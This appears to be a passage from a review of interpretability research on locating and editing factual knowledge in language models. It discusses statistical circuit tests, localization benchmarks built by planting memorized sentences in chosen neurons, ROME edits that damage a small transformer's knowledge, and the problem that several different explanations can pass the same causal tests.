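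A high score doesn't show that an explanation of the mechanism is complete. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction also requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any component out. An explanation of recall based on middle-layer MLP modules would therefore have to include the relation's separate contribution to the answer, or show that it can be left out.

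### Formal tests of a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a small part of a model carries out a task. They define a circuit as a set of connections between components that links the input to the output. To run a circuit alone, they replace the values passed along the other connections, for example with activations from a similar prompt.

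They test for three properties of an ideal circuit. The first is equivalence, which means that the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the condition is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{P}(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

With the chosen $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to win on 40% to 60% of prompts. The condition ignores the size of each win, so a circuit that wins narrowly on half the prompts and loses badly on the rest can still pass.

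The second is independence. After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. If the remaining model still does better on prompts where the full model scores higher, some relevant information lies outside the circuit. The third is minimality, which means the circuit contains no unnecessary connections. To test this, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and check whether removing an original connection has a larger effect than removing an added one.

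They applied these tests to two circuits that researchers had programmed into models and to four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the other name in a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
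| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Although the circuits for names and years failed, they reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Both also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit and 50% of the year circuit with little effect.

Measuring the damage from removal proved unreliable. For names and years, replacing activations throughout the model did less harm than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from similar prompts but not when they were zeros. An experiment that removes the Space Needle site would therefore need to try several kinds of replacement.

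Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one. None of the six circuits recalls facts. A middle-layer circuit for recall might fail the independence test, because Hochman and colleagues found that other layers can often supply the answer. But these tests couldn't separate the single-store account from the relay account, because a component that relays the tower's identity belongs in the circuit as much as one that stores its city.

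### Planting information in known weights

Researchers can test a localization method directly if they already know where the information is. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of the value vectors in a model's MLP modules, across all layers, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they could check whether a localization method found the neurons whose vectors they had trained.

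They tested five methods on four models. The best overall, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while preserving the memorized text. The researchers planted a sentence in 0.1% of the vectors, then used each method to select that many neurons. Hard Concrete found 46% to 56% of the right ones, depending on the model, and 68% to 94% when it could select five times as many. A gradient method like the one Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons identified 30% to 85%.

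The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) rates methods that intervene in a model as stronger causal evidence than gradient-based methods. In the planted test, however, removing neurons one at a time did about as well as the gradient method. Chang and colleagues suggest that removing single neurons doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

They also tested text that the models had memorized in ordinary training. Here they didn't know the true location, so they switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

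| Method | GPT-2 XL: target text | GPT-2 XL: other memorized texts | Pythia 6.9B: target text | Pythia 6.9B: other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Gradient method | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Switching off the chosen neurons damaged the model's memory of the target text much more than its memory of other texts, but it did affect some of the others. Switching off the neurons chosen for one postal address, for example, also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method selected some of the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

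In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers erased more of the target text than switching off 300 in any one layer except the first, where the damage extended to other texts. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model distributes its memory of a text over many layers. This is evidence against a single store, but if recall instead passed through a necessary step in each layer, switching off a few neurons in every layer would also do more damage than switching off the same number in one.

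These results don't transfer directly to the Space Needle example. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage word for word from knowing a fact, which a model can express in many ways. They searched only MLP neurons and didn't test causal tracing. The neurons they trained are also an imperfect answer key, because some of the trained vectors may not have contributed to the memory. More importantly, they decided where the new sentence went, whereas ordinary training can change every weight and may store a fact in several places. A method that can't find planted information is a poor guide to facts learned in ordinary training, but success on planted information doesn't guarantee that the method will find those facts.

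Chang and colleagues' planting procedure could make a model memorize a sentence using a randomly chosen 0.1% of its value vectors. If randomly chosen vectors can store new text, successfully writing a new fact into a layer is little evidence that training had put the old fact there.

### Editing a small model with known facts

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues controlled the facts instead of the location. They arranged 2,048 artificial entities in three rings, each in a different order, and trained a two-layer transformer on statements about which entity comes one to four places before or after another. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and could combine relations it had seen only separately.

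Before editing, the researchers checked two assumptions behind ROME. In causal tracing on 100 prompts, the first MLP module had a larger effect than the second. In the first module, prompts with the same answer also had similar keys and similar values, while a different fact had a clearly different key and value. The researchers consider this compatible with a key-value memory. But if prompts with the same answer already have similar keys, earlier parts of the network may have partly identified the answer. The facts' true location also remains unknown, because the researchers inferred it from tracing and didn't plant the facts in a known location.

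Using ROME in the first layer, they then moved an entity's neighbour to a new position. When the new answer was one place away from the old one, average recall of facts from the same ring fell by only 1.5 percentage points. When it was two places away, recall fell by 67 points, with almost the same loss in the other two rings. They also measured how much the edit distorted the distances between the entities' internal representations:

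$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{original}} \rVert_F}$$

Here $D$ is the table of distances between all pairs of entities, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. $R$ rose from 1.80 for edits of one place to 21.93 for edits of two.

The model passed the usual checks for ROME, but editing it there still destroyed most of its knowledge. This result is consistent with the single-store account, because one store can hold many overlapping facts. The model represents each token with only 24 numbers, so its 2,048 entities probably have heavily overlapping keys.

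Larger models showed the same tendency. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, using MEMIT to move the months of the year further from their correct order caused more distortion and hurt reasoning more. But in GPT-2 XL, moving 25 European cities to the most distant country in the model's representation caused only about 1.15 times as much distortion as moving them to the closest. The damage may have the same cause as in the small model, but its size evidently depends on the model and the facts being edited.

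### When several explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass even a well-designed test. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two versions always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

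The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect interchange score, with at least one for each algorithm. In a larger set of networks, none had exactly one valid interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network's neurons.

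Many of these explanations may differ only in minor details, so the counts may exaggerate the disagreement. But two algorithms with different steps both passed a causal test, which is a more serious problem for claims about mechanisms. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four tasks. A language model has to store many facts in the same weights, which could restrict the explanations further. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to large models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why.

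They also reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts or controls behaviour well enough for its purpose. Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds. A partial account of recall can be useful in the same way. If we know that a model assembles a subject's properties in its early-to-middle layers and that later layers read them, we can predict that an early edit will often fail when a question needs the edited fact in its second step, even if we don't know which weights hold the original fact. He and colleagues found this pattern.

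This reply is convincing only when the competing explanations predict the same results for everything a user wants to do. The single-store and relay accounts may both predict that an edit will produce "Paris", but only the single-store account implies that the edit has removed "Seattle".

### Stating the assumption behind the inference

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often treat a successful validation test as proof of a causal explanation without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. None of the ten papers they first examined had a section devoted to these assumptions, and a second audit of 30 papers, by two human coders, had similar results. The exact counts depended on the coding rules. They propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, how they identified the cause and what they assumed, then test at least one assumption and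 explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

The 2022 inference relies on the assumption that ROME would work less well in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The GPT-J results are evidence against this assumption, at least for success on the edited prompt.

Another assumption is that tracing finds the same place when the wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Space Needle's location in layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but in layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave layers 12, 16 and 20. Neighbouring layers often have similar tracing effects, so a small change could move the peak without moving the computation much. These results are a good reason not to assign a fact to one layer, but they don't rule out recall in a broader group of middle layers.
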